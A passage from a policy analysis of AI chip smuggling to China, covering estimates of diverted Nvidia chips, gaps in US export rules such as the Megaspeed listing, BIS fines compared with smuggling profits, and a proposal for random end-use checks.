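C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for diverted chips and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the true volume. The count covered only six months of government records and included only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

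Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a fifth of China's total computing power, and 660,000 would be about a third. That undermines Nvidia's claim that diversion is insignificant next to China's existing supply. Diverted chips would be only about 3% of the world's total, so Nvidia could fairly say that most of its chips go where they should, but the share of China's total matters more for a policy that aims to limit China's computing power.

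### When the rules are unclear

An inspector can find a chip at its listed location and still not know whether its sale was legal. For more than a year, this was true of chips at the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because some sellers doubted that the 2023 licence requirement for such buyers still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule.

Until BIS confirmed the licence requirement in its guidance of 31 May 2026, a seller that shipped H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could argue that shipments to Malaysia needed no destination licence and that no other enforceable rule covered the sale. Even if the argument was wrong, it could have kept the seller out of prison, because prosecutors in criminal export cases must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent, though a company could point out that BIS took a year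 to clear up the confusion.

The uncertainty was probably most useful to firms that preferred not to ask for advice. A careful company would have asked or refused the order, and could have lost the sale to a less careful competitor. The guidance removed uncertainty as an excuse for later sales, but it can't easily settle questions about earlier ones.

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, noticed that when Commerce listed Megaspeed, it left out a footnote that normally extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so he argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

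BIS seems to be right about advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers them worldwide. Under the listing, officials will also presume denial of any application from Megaspeed. Weaker chips from foreign factories could still fall outside the listing. Suppliers that want to obey it need a lawyer to work out whether it covers those chips, and others can argue that it doesn't.

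### Fines and profits

BIS reported penalties of about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Of the 2025 total, $108 million was administrative and $216 million came from criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. A settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the administrative penalties. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million, the legal maximum.

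Neither of these companies was smuggling AI chips, so the record totals are weak evidence of how severely the government punishes chip smugglers. The bureau's list of criminal convictions for fiscal 2025 also includes people who trafficked drugs, sent guns to Mexico or exported stolen cars.

The profits from smuggling chips are probably much larger than the fines. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025. At about $31,000 each, roughly the price per chip its figures imply for the Super Micro servers, they would have cost $8.8 billion. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, sellers would have made $4.4 billion before paying brokers and shippers. All of BIS's penalties in 2025, for goods of every kind, equal about 7% of that, or about 19% if the calculation uses Epoch AI's low estimate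 of 110,000 chips.

For a single order, the law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If m is the smuggler's markup as a share of the purchase price and p is the chance of paying the maximum fine, smuggling pays when:

m > 2 × p

To remove the profit from smuggling, officials would have to impose the maximum fine on at least a quarter of smuggled orders if the markup is 50%, and on at least half if it is 100%. H200 servers in China have tripled in price, so a smuggler who could still buy them abroad at the old price would have a markup of 200%. At that markup, even if officials imposed the maximum fine on every order, they would only cancel the profit.

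The calculation leaves out prison, which may deter people more than a fine. The main charge in the Super Micro case carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, as Clough (2026) reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

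Fines have little effect on a front company that has no assets left when investigators arrive, so the government's best targets are the American suppliers and employees a smuggler needs. This partly explains why prosecutors have concentrated on people at server makers and resellers.

### Are the cases good news?

The administration presents the prosecutions as proof that enforcement works. It has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and export indictments of all kinds rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments, and Epoch AI thinks breaking up several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips.

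The high price of smuggled chips supports this view. If anyone could ship H200s to China without risk, competition among smugglers would push the Chinese price down towards the price elsewhere. A large markup suggests smuggling is difficult, risky or both, and Chinese companies that pay it can buy fewer chips with the same money.

Critics see the size of the known cases as proof of how many chips get through. In the Super Micro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In several known cases, the authorities acted only after many chips had left.

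The number of prosecutions doesn't show whether officials can find diverted chips, because it would rise if investigators got better at their work or if smuggling grew. Prices don't show this clearly either, because a higher markup could come from better enforcement, stronger demand or Beijing's own limits on imports. In 2026 all three may have contributed.

Random checks would be more informative, and they have recently become easier to organise. Since November, BIS has begun to learn from licences and monthly reports who receives new advanced chips in five countries. It could pick some of the buyers it visits at random from those records and publish the share that failed. These checks would miss chips that were never recorded, but officials would learn more from a rise or fall in the failure rate than from another record year for fines. Random checks would also leave fewer visits for suspicious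 buyers, and BIS has only 12 officers abroad.
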